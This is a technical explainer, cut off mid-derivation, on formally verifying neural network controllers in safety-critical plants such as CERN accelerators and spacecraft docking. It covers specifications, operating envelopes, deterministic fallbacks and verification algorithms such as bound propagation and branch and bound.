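# Formal verification and deterministic fallbacks for machine learning in safety-critical control: what can and cannot be guaranteed

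## The control loop, the learned controller and what counts as a guarantee

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. A deterministic fallback is a simple, predictable controller or protective circuit that takes over when a more complicated controller is about to cause harm. Both ideas are older than modern machine learning, but they are now also applied to learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Most learned controllers are neural networks. They often perform very well, but nobody can tell by reading one what it will do in a situation absent from its training. If one is to control a vehicle, a chemical plant or a particle accelerator, somebody has to work out what can be guaranteed about the whole machine, and under what conditions.

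### The parts of the loop

The cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN are a simple example of a control loop. Hot water enters a tower at the top and falls as a spray, giving up heat to air that a fan draws in from below. The tower is the plant, meaning the physical system under control. Sensors measure the temperature of the water leaving the tower, the supply temperature, and the "wet-bulb" temperature of the outside air, which limits how far evaporation can cool the water. The controller uses these readings to choose an operating mode (spray with the fan on, spray with the fan off, or bypass the spray) and, if the fan is on, its speed. The valves and fan motor are the actuators, which carry out these decisions. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as keeping the outlet water within strict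 temperature limits while the tower uses as little energy as possible.

The word "loop" matters. A faster fan cools the water, the cooler water changes the next reading, and the next reading changes the fan speed. Engineers call plant and controller together the closed loop, and its behaviour can be bad even when every single decision looks reasonable. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, write it as three equations:

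$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t, t), \qquad u_t = \kappa(r_t, y_t, t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the plant at time step $t$, $y_t$ is what the sensors report, $r_t$ is the target and $u_t$ is the command. The function $f$ is the physics, $h$ the sensors and $\kappa$ the controller. If the sensors deliver the whole state exactly, which is a strong assumption, and the target and the physics do not change with time, the three functions combine into one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller $\pi$ that acts on the state directly, and defines $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$. Whether the loop is safe then depends on where repeatedly applying $g$ takes the state.

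### What a neural network computes, and where it sits

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It passes a list of input numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. The most common is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Li and colleagues use the toy example $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+3$, which equals 3 for every $x$ up to one half and then rises with slope 2, reaching 6 at $x = 2$. The nonlinear function is needed because any stack of layers would otherwise reduce to a single linear formula. Layers with ReLUs can approximate very complicated functions using flat pieces joined at kinks.

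The network that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied for the cooling towers takes the three temperatures as inputs, passes them through four hidden layers of eight units each, and outputs a mode and a fan speed. It has only a few hundred weights, but reading them would not help anyone predict the fan speed for a given set of temperatures.

Training sets the weights. The cooling-tower network learned to imitate model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model of the plant to simulate the near future, solves for the best acceptable sequence of commands, applies the first one and repeats the process. This takes more memory and computing power than a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged industrial computer that runs such equipment, can easily supply. A trained network needs much less of both. The other common training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program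 tries out commands in a simulator or on the real machine, receives a score for each result, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network is usually an ordinary function that always gives the same output for the same input, which makes proof possible.

Fink and colleagues distinguish three roles for a network in a control loop. It can be a model of the plant, standing in for $f$; an estimator, inferring from the signals a quantity that no sensor measures directly; or the controller, standing in for $\kappa$. People do confuse these roles, and Santamaria Garcia (2026) spends several slides of a talk on accelerators stressing that a learned policy, the map from observation to action, is not a surrogate model. The difference matters greatly for safety. At the Fermilab Booster, an accelerator near Chicago, researchers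 trained one network on operating data to mimic a magnet power supply, then trained a second network against it as a controller. Errors in the first network can do damage only through what the second learns from it, whereas errors in the second, once it is connected, affect the magnets directly.

Much of the recent practical experience comes from particle accelerators. In 2020, Kain, Hirlander and colleagues reported tests of learned beam steering at two CERN machines, the AWAKE electron line and the LINAC4 linear accelerator, where the controller adjusts corrector magnets to keep the beam on its intended path. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) reports that training on the real AWAKE line with eleven adjustable settings took about half an hour of beam time. A second controller, trained only in simulation, brought the beam to within 2 mm of its reference path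 in one or two corrections. *First Experimental Demonstration of Machine Learning-Based Tuning* (Haj Tahar, July 2026) describes a learned controller that ran an operational cyclotron at the Swiss institute PSI in closed loop during a 12-day campaign.

The best-documented case of routine use is "bunch splitting" in CERN's Proton Synchrotron, where radio-frequency fields divide each bunch of protons into three. Wulff and Lasheen (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, combined two of the roles. An estimator network makes a first rough correction from the measured bunch shapes, and two learned controllers then refine the phases and the voltage of the fields. Operators could run the system on demand from 2023, and it has run automatically since March 2025. The cooling-tower network was only a preliminary version, and Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) state in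 their slides, *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, that it had not yet been deployed.

Controllers are also getting much larger. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints by writing and running code. After five practice rounds per task, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. It succeeded every time at fitting parts onto a conveyor cart, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. According to Fink and colleagues, the best verification tools have proved properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLUs. A frontier language model is many orders of magnitude larger. It also writes a new program for each task, so there is no single fixed function from measurements to commands to analyse.

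### Guarantee, probability, test result

A guarantee here means that if assumptions $A$ hold, then property $P$ holds for every state $x$ in a set $X$. Li and colleagues write the mathematical core in the standard form "$F(x) > 0$ for all $x$ in a box". For example, to express that the fan never runs below 60%, $F$ can be the fan speed minus 60, plus a small tolerance so that exactly 60% is allowed.

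In the cooling tower example, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let $X$ be every combination of the three temperatures within set ranges, in steps of a tenth of a degree. They checked whether the fan speed always lies between 60% and 100% in the fan-on mode. The tools found temperatures at which it did not, and the researchers confirmed the fault by replaying a counterexample in a PLC simulator. They also checked that none of the three scores the network uses to pick a mode ever becomes negative through arithmetic overflow, and this property held. The result is a modest guarantee, but it covers every combination in $X$, including those that nobody would have thought to try. It assumes that the temperatures stay within the set ranges and that the PLC does its arithmetic in the same way as the program under analysis. If either assumption fails, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the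 machine.

The guarantee also covers only the network, not the water temperature. Even if the fan always ran in its proper band, the water could still get too hot, because its temperature also depends on the tower, the weather and the heat load. A claim that the temperature stays within limits at every time step is a claim about the closed loop. Proving it requires a model of the plant, which becomes another assumption. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left that step to future work. Many disputes about whether a system "has been verified" are about this difference between verifying the component and verifying the loop.

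A probabilistic guarantee is weaker. It bounds the probability that $P$ fails by $\varepsilon$, provided that states follow the distribution $D$. One can compute such a bound by sampling inputs or by propagating a probability distribution through the network layer by layer. The bound applies only while conditions continue to resemble $D$, so one computed from ten mild summers is unreliable in a heat wave. It also allows exceptions, which add up quickly in control. A controller that issues a command every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 decisions a day, so a one-in-a-million chance of a bad command means nearly one bad command a day on average. Bad commands may also come in clusters, because water temperature changes slowly and a network that errs at one reading will probably err at the next, almost identical one.

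Tests show what happened in particular cases. A single failure refutes any claim that covers that case, but passes are harder to interpret. Wulff and Lasheen evaluated each of their two learned controllers on 50 simulated episodes, and both succeeded every time. Even if those episodes were a fair sample of future use, that result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6% for each controller. They were not a fair sample. On the real accelerator, the controllers were unreliable on their own because they struggled whenever the initial phase error was large, and only the combination with the estimator worked. The later evidence is better. In three months of logs from beam delivery to the LHC, the system restored beam quality within ten corrections whenever it degraded, which is good reason to trust the system in similar conditions.

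Testing a program on every possible input proves how it behaves. The cooling-tower inputs allow $51 \times 41 \times 131 = 273{,}921$ combinations, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested them all in 288 seconds, faster than most of their formal tools could settle a single property. This is practical only for small problems. If each temperature were measured to a hundredth of a degree, the same ranges would hold about 261 million combinations, which would take about three days to test at that speed. A few more sensors would make the method impractical. Conventional software has the same problem. At GSI, a German accelerator laboratory, the program that keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam has too many possible configurations to test exhaustively. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes how a team from CERN verified it formally instead.

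### Proving the controller or bounding it

Engineers can get a guarantee for a machine with a learned controller in two broad ways. They can prove a property of the controller, either alone or together with a model of the plant, or they can leave the controller unverified and limit what it can do.

Industry has long used the second approach with ordinary controllers. *Instrumentation, Field Network and Process Automation for the Cryogenic System* describes a control system for an LHC cryogenic test installation that gave each control routine four modes, in rising order of priority: automatic, forced by the process, manual and interlocked. In automatic mode the controller set the output, but in interlocked mode the system drove the output to a safe position regardless of what the controller calculated. The same safety argument would hold if a neural network replaced the conventional controller,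 because it doesn't depend on how the controller calculates its output. It does require that the interlock's sensor works, that the actuator moves on command, and that a safe position exists. A valve usually has one, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so some designs need a complete second controller that can take over.

Some safety measures do not bound the controller in this sense. Anzalone finds that all existing deployments of reinforcement learning on accelerators rely on penalties in the training score, restarting the episode after a violation, or clipping the commands, and that none offers a formal safety guarantee. Hirlaender, Mironova and colleagues similarly criticize "soft constraints" in simulation-trained controllers in *Causal GP-MPC*. A penalty makes bad commands less likely but rules out none of them, and a restart happens only after the limit has been crossed.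 Clipping does impose a bound, but only on the quantity it clips. The Proton Synchrotron controllers can change a phase by at most 10 degrees per step and the voltage by at most 2%, but five phase steps in the same direction still add up to 50 degrees, so preventing harm that depends on the total change requires a limit on the total.

The choice between proof and bounding depends mostly on the controller's size and how well engineers understand the plant. Proof suits small networks with good plant models, and where it succeeds the controller can run at full performance without a monitor. Bounding works for a controller of any size, including a language model, but the monitor must step in at the right time. If it acts too late, the guarantee fails, and if it acts too early, the plant keeps losing the performance that the learned controller was installed to provide. The two methods also combine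 well, because it is much easier to prove properties of a monitor and a simple fallback than of the network they supervise. Both methods must start from an exact definition of which states belong to $X$ and what $P$ forbids.

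## Writing down the operating envelope and the safety requirement

A verifier can check only what engineers specify. They must write down the operating envelope, which is the set of conditions, states and disturbances within which they claim safety, and the requirement that must hold inside it. Writing these down is often harder than the proof. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes knowing which properties to specify as one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods.

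### From hazard to formula

Fink and colleagues describe a three-step workflow that recent standards on machine learning recommend. A functional safety engineer analyses the risks together with people who know the plant, and writes high-level safety requirements. A control engineer turns each requirement into a bound on physical quantities, such as "the temperature must never go above 60°C". A formal methods expert then encodes the bound as a formula or an equation that a tool can read. The three usually have to repeat these steps several times before the formula matches what the safety engineer intended.

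Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used this approach for a robot that helps people dress. The hazard analysis covered what would happen if an action by one of the robot's functions were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value, and a separate analysis covered human errors. Together they produced 146 requirements in ordinary English. Two researchers spent ten weeks rewriting these in the restricted English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates it into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. The count changed to 117 distinct requirements because some hazards had led to the same requirement and some sentences contained more than one.

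Much of the effort went into deciding what the English meant. "Timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds, and detecting potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with probability at least 0.9. Both numbers came from an expert's experience in the laboratory. Writing the numbers down lets people dispute them. For example, a robot that misses one potential collision in ten satisfies the second formula. The tool's consistency check also found a conflict between one rule that required the robot to confirm ambiguous or risky commands at once and two others that required it to consult several input channels before confirming. In four of the six groups of requirements, the check showed that the robot's starting state had not been properly defined.

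The three professions misunderstand each other because they learned different mathematics. Fink and colleagues explain that control engineers think in terms of smooth systems and convergence, safety engineers in terms of risks and the standards for reducing them, and formal methods experts in terms of logic. A control engineer would accept "the temperature should stabilize around 30°C" as a requirement, but a logician needs to know how close, by when, and whether the temperature may drift away again. One benchmark in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a yearly competition for closed-loop verification tools, specifies all three for a pole balanced on a cart. From 8 to 10 seconds after the start, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must each stay within 0.001 of zero.

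A team can also prove the wrong claim if it doesn't notice that a term has several meanings. The CERN review uses "reachability" in one place to mean that the network's output always lies in a safe set, and in another to mean that at least one input produces a fan speed in a given range. In the competition report, a reachability specification requires a vehicle to arrive at a target. In FRET, "immediately" means at the same logical time step, so a requirement that uses it doesn't limit how many milliseconds a real motor takes to stop.

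### Static and temporal requirements

A static requirement concerns a single evaluation of the network $f$. For every input in a set $X$, the output must lie in a set $Y$:

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y.$$

The check on the cooling tower's fan speed was of this kind. A temporal requirement concerns the state of the plant over a period $T$, during which it must stay in a safe set $S$:

$$\forall t \in T:\; x_t \in S.$$

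Hazard analyses mostly produce temporal requirements. Static properties are easier to check, but proving one does not show that a temporal requirement holds. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which uses 45 small networks to advise turns away from an intruder. One well-known static property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran analysed the temporal requirement on the closed loop, including what the networks advise in the following seconds. They found encounters that end in a collision, even when the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows the advice instantly and the intruder flies straight.

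Temporal requirements divide further into safety and liveness properties. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell et al., 2024) defines a safety property as requiring that the system never enter a bad state, and a liveness property as requiring that it eventually enter a good one. A finite recording can show that a system violated a safety property but not a liveness property, since the good state might still come later, so engineers often add a deadline. Most controllers need both kinds of property, because a spacecraft could satisfy a speed limit by never moving and so never reach its destination.

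### A worked example: the docking speed limit

In the competition's spacecraft benchmark, an active "deputy" craft approaches a passive "chief". The requirement in words, as *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) puts it for a related task, is that the deputy must slow down as it gets closer, which reduces the risk of a high-speed collision and the danger if something fails. Sasaki and colleagues state it as a formula that must hold for 40 seconds:

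$$\sqrt{\dot s_x^2 + \dot s_y^2} \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}.$$

The left side is the deputy's speed in metres per second, and the square root on the right is its distance from the chief in metres. The constant $n = 0.001027$ per second is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, about once every 102 minutes. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s at the chief and about 0.405 m/s 100 m away.

The slope $2n$ comes from orbital mechanics. The deputy can coast around the chief in a closed ellipse without using fuel, which makes the ellipse a convenient parking orbit after a fault. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) gives the equations. For an ellipse in the orbital plane with short half-axis $b$, the position is $(b\sin\nu,\ 2b\cos\nu)$ and the velocity is $(bn\cos\nu,\ -2bn\sin\nu)$, where $\nu$ is an angle that advances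 as the craft goes round. The speed peaks at $2bn$ where the distance is smallest, at $b$, so speed never exceeds $2n$ times distance and the limit permits every one of these parking orbits.

The starting set needs to be checked before running a verifier, because a single start above the speed limit would make the requirement false regardless of the controller. The benchmark lets each position coordinate lie between 70 and 106 m and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. The limit is lowest at the nearest corner, $\sqrt{70^2+70^2} = 98.99$ m away, where it is 0.4033 m/s. The highest starting speed is $\sqrt{0.28^2+0.28^2} = 0.3960$ m/s, so every start is at least 0.007 m/s below the limit.

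That margin is thin. A deputy that started at the nearest corner and headed straight for the chief at top speed with its thrusters off would break the limit after about 11 seconds. The controller therefore has to act, and it has to do so while a violation can still be prevented. A badly chosen requirement can permit states where it is already too late. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that has hit nothing yet but is already going too fast to stop. That problem does not arise here. A formula that Dunlap and colleagues derived puts the braking needed within 150 m at under 0.003 m/s², and the one-newton thrust they assume gives a 12 kg craft 0.083 m/s².

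The formula may still need rewriting to suit the verifier. Mandal and colleagues worked on the same speed limit with a verifier that requires piecewise-linear formulas, so they replaced each square root with the largest of many projections onto fixed directions. They rounded the speed up and the distance down. Any state that passes the rewritten test therefore also passes the original, so a proof of the rewritten limit also proves the original one. If they had rounded the other way, the verifier could have "proved" that a craft met the limit when it was slightly over it.

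Other teams have turned the same English sentence into different limits. Dunlap and colleagues, working in three dimensions, used a slope of $4n$, which allows 0.61 m/s at 100 m. The inspection study used $7.5n$, which allows 0.97 m/s for the same orbit. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) kept $2n$ but measured distance from the edge of a 10-metre docking zone, which allows only 0.385 m/s. Under that limit, the fastest starts at the benchmark's nearest corner would already be violations. A proof for a strict limit also covers looser ones, but not the reverse.

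### What the envelope must list

The starting set is only one entry in the envelope. Sasaki and colleagues define the others for the docking benchmark as follows.

| Entry | What to state | Docking benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Every state in which the controller may take over | 70 to 106 m and −0.28 to 0.28 m/s on each axis |
| Disturbances | Largest outside push or change in load | None |
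| Sensor error | Noise, delay and lost readings | None; the controller receives the exact state |
| Plant parameters | Ranges for mass, friction, wear and so on | Mass exactly 12 kg, $n$ exactly 0.001027 per second |
| Actuators | Limits, and how faithfully they follow commands | Thrust exactly as commanded |
| Timing | How often commands change, and how late they arrive | Every second, with no delay |

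The "none" and "exactly" entries are also assumptions. A real craft gets lighter as it burns fuel, and its thrusters are imperfect. Other benchmarks in the competition include some of these effects. One wheeled vehicle has a small bounded error in its acceleration, and the cart-pole system has a controller delay of 0.02 seconds.

The requirement must also specify whether it applies between control steps. For simplicity, Bak and Tran checked for collisions once a second. Their aircraft can each fly at up to 1,200 feet per second, and the forbidden zone around the intruder is 1,000 feet across. In a head-on encounter at full speed, the other aircraft would cross that zone in 0.42 seconds, so a check once a second could miss it. The collisions they found are real, but a safety proof using the same checks would not rule out collisions between them. Kresse and colleagues avoid this problem by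 requiring every state between two control steps to be safe as well.

Published work states few assumptions about sensors. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and run-time protection of physical systems. More than half of the labels they assigned concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Deployed systems may be better documented, but anyone who uses a published guarantee should assume that it depends on good sensors unless the paper states otherwise.

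### How a specification misses the danger

The worst failure is to leave a hazard out of the requirements, because a verifier cannot detect that a requirement is missing. The docking formula limits only speed, so a deputy that drifts into the chief's solar panel at 0.2 m/s still satisfies it. The inspection study therefore adds separate constraints against collision and against straying more than 800 m away. *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also mentions the need to keep the docking port in the sensor's view and thruster exhaust off the target. FRET's check can find contradictory requirements, but only people who know the plant can notice a hazard that the requirements omit.

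An envelope can also be much narrower than real use. In the training environment of *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), the deputy starts anywhere in a ring between 100 and 150 m from the chief. The competition's starting positions form a square with about 3% of that ring's area. The 40-second limit narrows the claim further, because a deputy that obeys the speed limit cannot get closer than about 83 m in that time. Even a complete proof would therefore cover none of the final approach, and CORA, one of the competing tools, could not produce one. Mandal and colleagues covered the final approach but cut the starting distance from 150 m to 5 m.

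Benchmarks can reasonably do this, since they publish their ranges. Problems arise when someone quotes the result without the range, or shrinks the range until the proof succeeds. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA verified the cart-pole system only after its developers had cut the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. The proof is valid but covers only that small region, so anyone who relies on it needs a separate argument that the plant will always start there.

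Operators can use an envelope only if they can tell when the plant has left it, but some envelopes depend on conditions that nobody measures. In the docking benchmark, a velocity sensor with an error of 0.01 m/s could not confirm that the fastest start at the nearest corner is legal, because the margin there is smaller than the error. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a controller with a condition that is easier to check. Its safety proof holds as long as at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements go missing, and a simple counter can track that. By contrast, if a proof assumes that the intruder flies straight, operators can detect a violation only after the intruder has stopped doing so.

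### Requirements with no formula

The requirement "do not hit a pedestrian" is clear in English, and any hazard analysis for a self-driving car will contain it. A static version for a camera network would have to begin "for every image that contains a pedestrian", and nobody can specify that set of images. *CAMUS* (2019) explains that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few make sense and no one can describe which ones do. A program that identified pedestrians without error could define the set, but it would already solve the problem that the requirement was meant to test. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a pedestrian by parts does not help, because legs, arms and heads have no definition in pixels either.

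Two substitutes are common. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), most specifications use small regions around each training image. A proof over these regions can show that slight changes to a training image do not change the network's answer, but it does not cover a pedestrian who looks unlike any in the training data. *CAMUS* proposes using a simulator instead, and defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws when someone places one in the scene. This definition can be written as a formula, but the formula covers only simulated pedestrians.

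For many systems, it is better to state the requirement on the physical state rather than on the pixels. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), on landing aircraft by camera, defines a requirement as a set of physical states that the system must stay in. For the car, the requirement could be that the gap to every person stays above zero while the car is moving. Engineers can then work backwards to what perception must deliver. The method in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first checks the rest of the system with perfect perception, then computes the weakest assumption about the perception network's outputs that still keeps the whole system safe, and monitors that assumption during operation. This gives the camera network a requirement that can be written as a formula, for example that its distance estimate is within half a metre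 of the true distance.

Proving that the network meets this requirement for every image means reasoning about pixels again, so people usually measure the network's errors instead. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and the network with a probabilistic map from true states to estimates. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) warns that a network can be less accurate in a new environment than such an analysis assumes.

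The replacement works best when something other than the camera can check the estimate. A runway has a known position, so satellite navigation can reveal a bad reading. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the estimates will not include them, and a monitor that receives only the estimates will not react. Some requirements also concern appearance itself. A car that must obey a police officer's hand signal has to recognise the signal, and no bound on positions and speeds can replace that requirement.

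## Proving a property of the neural network by itself

Static requirements, which concern only the network, are the easiest to prove. Verifiers, the programs that check them, usually search for a counterexample, an input in the stated set $X$ whose output falls outside the permitted set $Y$. If they find one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input. If they show that no counterexample exists, the property holds. They may also run out of time before doing either, which leaves the property neither proved nor disproved.

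### Exact encodings

A ReLU network consists of weighted sums and ReLUs. The sums are linear, and solvers for linear constraints are old and fast, so all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active, passing a positive input through unchanged, or inactive, replacing a negative input with zero. Fixing the state of every ReLU reduces the network to one linear formula, and a solver can quickly decide whether that case contains a counterexample. However, a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ cases.

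One exact method uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that combines logic with arithmetic. The engineer writes each ReLU as "if $x \ge 0$ then $y = x$, else $y = 0$" and adds the weights and the opposite of the desired property. The solver then checks whether any values satisfy all these conditions at once. General-purpose SMT solvers do this badly. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave four of them eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs, with four hours for each query. Two solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each.

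The other exact method is mixed-integer programming, in which some variables can take only whole-number values. If a ReLU's input $x$ lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, a few inequalities and an on/off variable $a$ describe its output $y$ exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - \ell(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, then $y \le ua$ forces $y$ to zero. If $a = 1$, then $y \le x$ and $y \ge x$ together force $y = x$. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) also explains that if $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the permitted points $(x, y)$ fill the triangle with corners $(\ell, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU.

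Solvers begin with this relaxed version, because it is linear, and then fix the on/off variables one at a time. How fast they finish depends heavily on $\ell$ and $u$. At $x = 0$, where the true value of $y$ is 0, the relaxed version allows $y$ to reach 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1, and 500 with bounds of −1000 and 1000. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) points out that tight bounds let the solver discard more cases early. When Katz and colleagues tried the commercial solver Gurobi, it answered three of the eight queries within a second or so and timed out on the rest. They had used a single very large constant in place of the bounds, which probably hurt its performance.

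The same encoding can also measure how far a property extends. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), a paper on power systems, uses it to compute the largest input region in which a network's classification stays the same. Engineers who are still deciding how wide to make the envelope may find this more useful than a yes-or-no answer for one fixed region.

Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Most ReLUs never need splitting, because after about a tenth of them were split, the bounds often fixed the state of all the others. Reluplex solved all eight queries, seven of them in under ten seconds.

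### Bounding the output

Most current verifiers first try something cheaper, which is to compute a range that certainly contains the output. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how this works:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

This network computes the absolute value of $x$, so its true maximum is 1. Suppose that the requirement is $y < 1.1$.

Interval propagation passes ranges forward through the network. Each of the two ReLUs receives a number between −1 and 1, so each outputs a number between 0 and 1. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose a bound to prove that $y \le 1$. The bound is loose because the method doesn't account for the two ReLUs sharing an input, which prevents both from being large at once. Splitting the input range at $x = 0$ fixes this. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second ReLU receives no positive numbers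 and outputs 0, so $y$ is at most 1. The same argument with the ReLUs swapped covers the other half, which proves that $y \le 1$ over the whole range.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared input by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. Li and colleagues give the lines for a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(z - \ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

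The upper line is the top edge of the triangle from the mixed-integer encoding. If $z$ can't change sign, no approximation is necessary, because the ReLU equals either $z$ or 0 throughout. In the example $\ell = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both ReLUs, so

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} \;=\; 1.$$

The two $x$ terms cancel, and the method finds the true maximum without a split.

For a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works back towards the input. It first writes the requirement as $F(x) > 0$, where $F$ is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs. To get a lower bound on $F$, it replaces every ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and every ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. It then substitutes the formula for each ReLU's input, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's ReLUs, and repeats the process until only the network's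 inputs remain. The result is a single linear bound, $F(x) \ge a^\top x + b$. Its minimum over a box in which each input $x_i$ lies between $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ is easy to find, because each input should sit at its lower end if its coefficient is positive and at its upper end if it is negative:

$$\min_{\ell \le x \le u}\left(a^\top x + b\right) \;=\; (a^+)^\top \ell + (a^-)^\top u + b.$$

$a^+$ keeps the positive entries of $a$ and replaces the others with zero, and $a^-$ does the same for the negative entries. If the minimum is above zero, the requirement holds everywhere in the box. In the example, $F = 1.1 - y$, so $a = 0$, $b = 0.1$, and the minimum is 0.1.

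The lines depend on the range of each ReLU's input, which the verifier can find by treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output. This is practical because one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic step of training.

The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen freely, but a bad choice makes the bound looser. For the same network, slopes of 1 and 0 for the two ReLUs give only $y \ge x$, and so a lower bound of −1. Equal slopes give $y \ge 0$, which is exact. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), searches for good slopes automatically, and the α in its name refers to them.

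### Branch and bound

Even the best slopes can fail to prove a true property. The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to a peak of 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Over the range from −1 to 1, the best possible lines prove only that $y \le 0.75$, which is too loose to establish a requirement of $y < 0.6$. Splitting the range at $x = 0$ gives a tight enough bound. For $x \le 0$, both ReLUs output 0, so $y = 0$. For $x \ge 0$, the first ReLU equals $x$, and bounding the second from below with a line of slope one half gives $y \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$.

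Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes a bound for the whole box, and if that bound doesn't prove the property, it cuts the box in two and tries each half. It discards every piece on which it proves the property and keeps cutting the rest. Smaller pieces give tighter lines, and more ReLUs stay in one state throughout the piece. A simple rule is to cut the longest side of the box. According to Li and colleagues, it is usually better to cut the input with the largest value of $|a_i|(u_i - \ell_i)$, because that input contributes most to the looseness of the bound. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

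Splitting the input ranges works well when there are only a few inputs. An image may have thousands, and halving each range once would produce too many boxes to check. Verifiers for large networks therefore split on the state of individual ReLUs, with one branch for active and one for inactive. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of including these constraints in the linear bounds.

In practice the verifier begins with an attack, following the gradient from many random inputs towards a violation, because a counterexample ends the search. If the attack fails, the verifier runs one pass of bound propagation, and if that is inconclusive, it runs branch and bound.

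A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. Bound propagation is sound because it computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If every output in the set is acceptable, so is every real output. A complete verifier settles every question it accepts, given enough time. Bound propagation without splitting is not complete, because impossible outputs in the set can prevent it from proving a true property. Branch and bound over all the ReLU states is complete, because at worst it checks every case. Users always set a time limit, so even a complete verifier can return "unknown", which is not evidence for or against the network. Soundness also depends on exact arithmetic, which most tools give up for speed.

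### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a famous logic problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations, and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause. One ReLU can represent a clause. If true is 1 and false is 0, then

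$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

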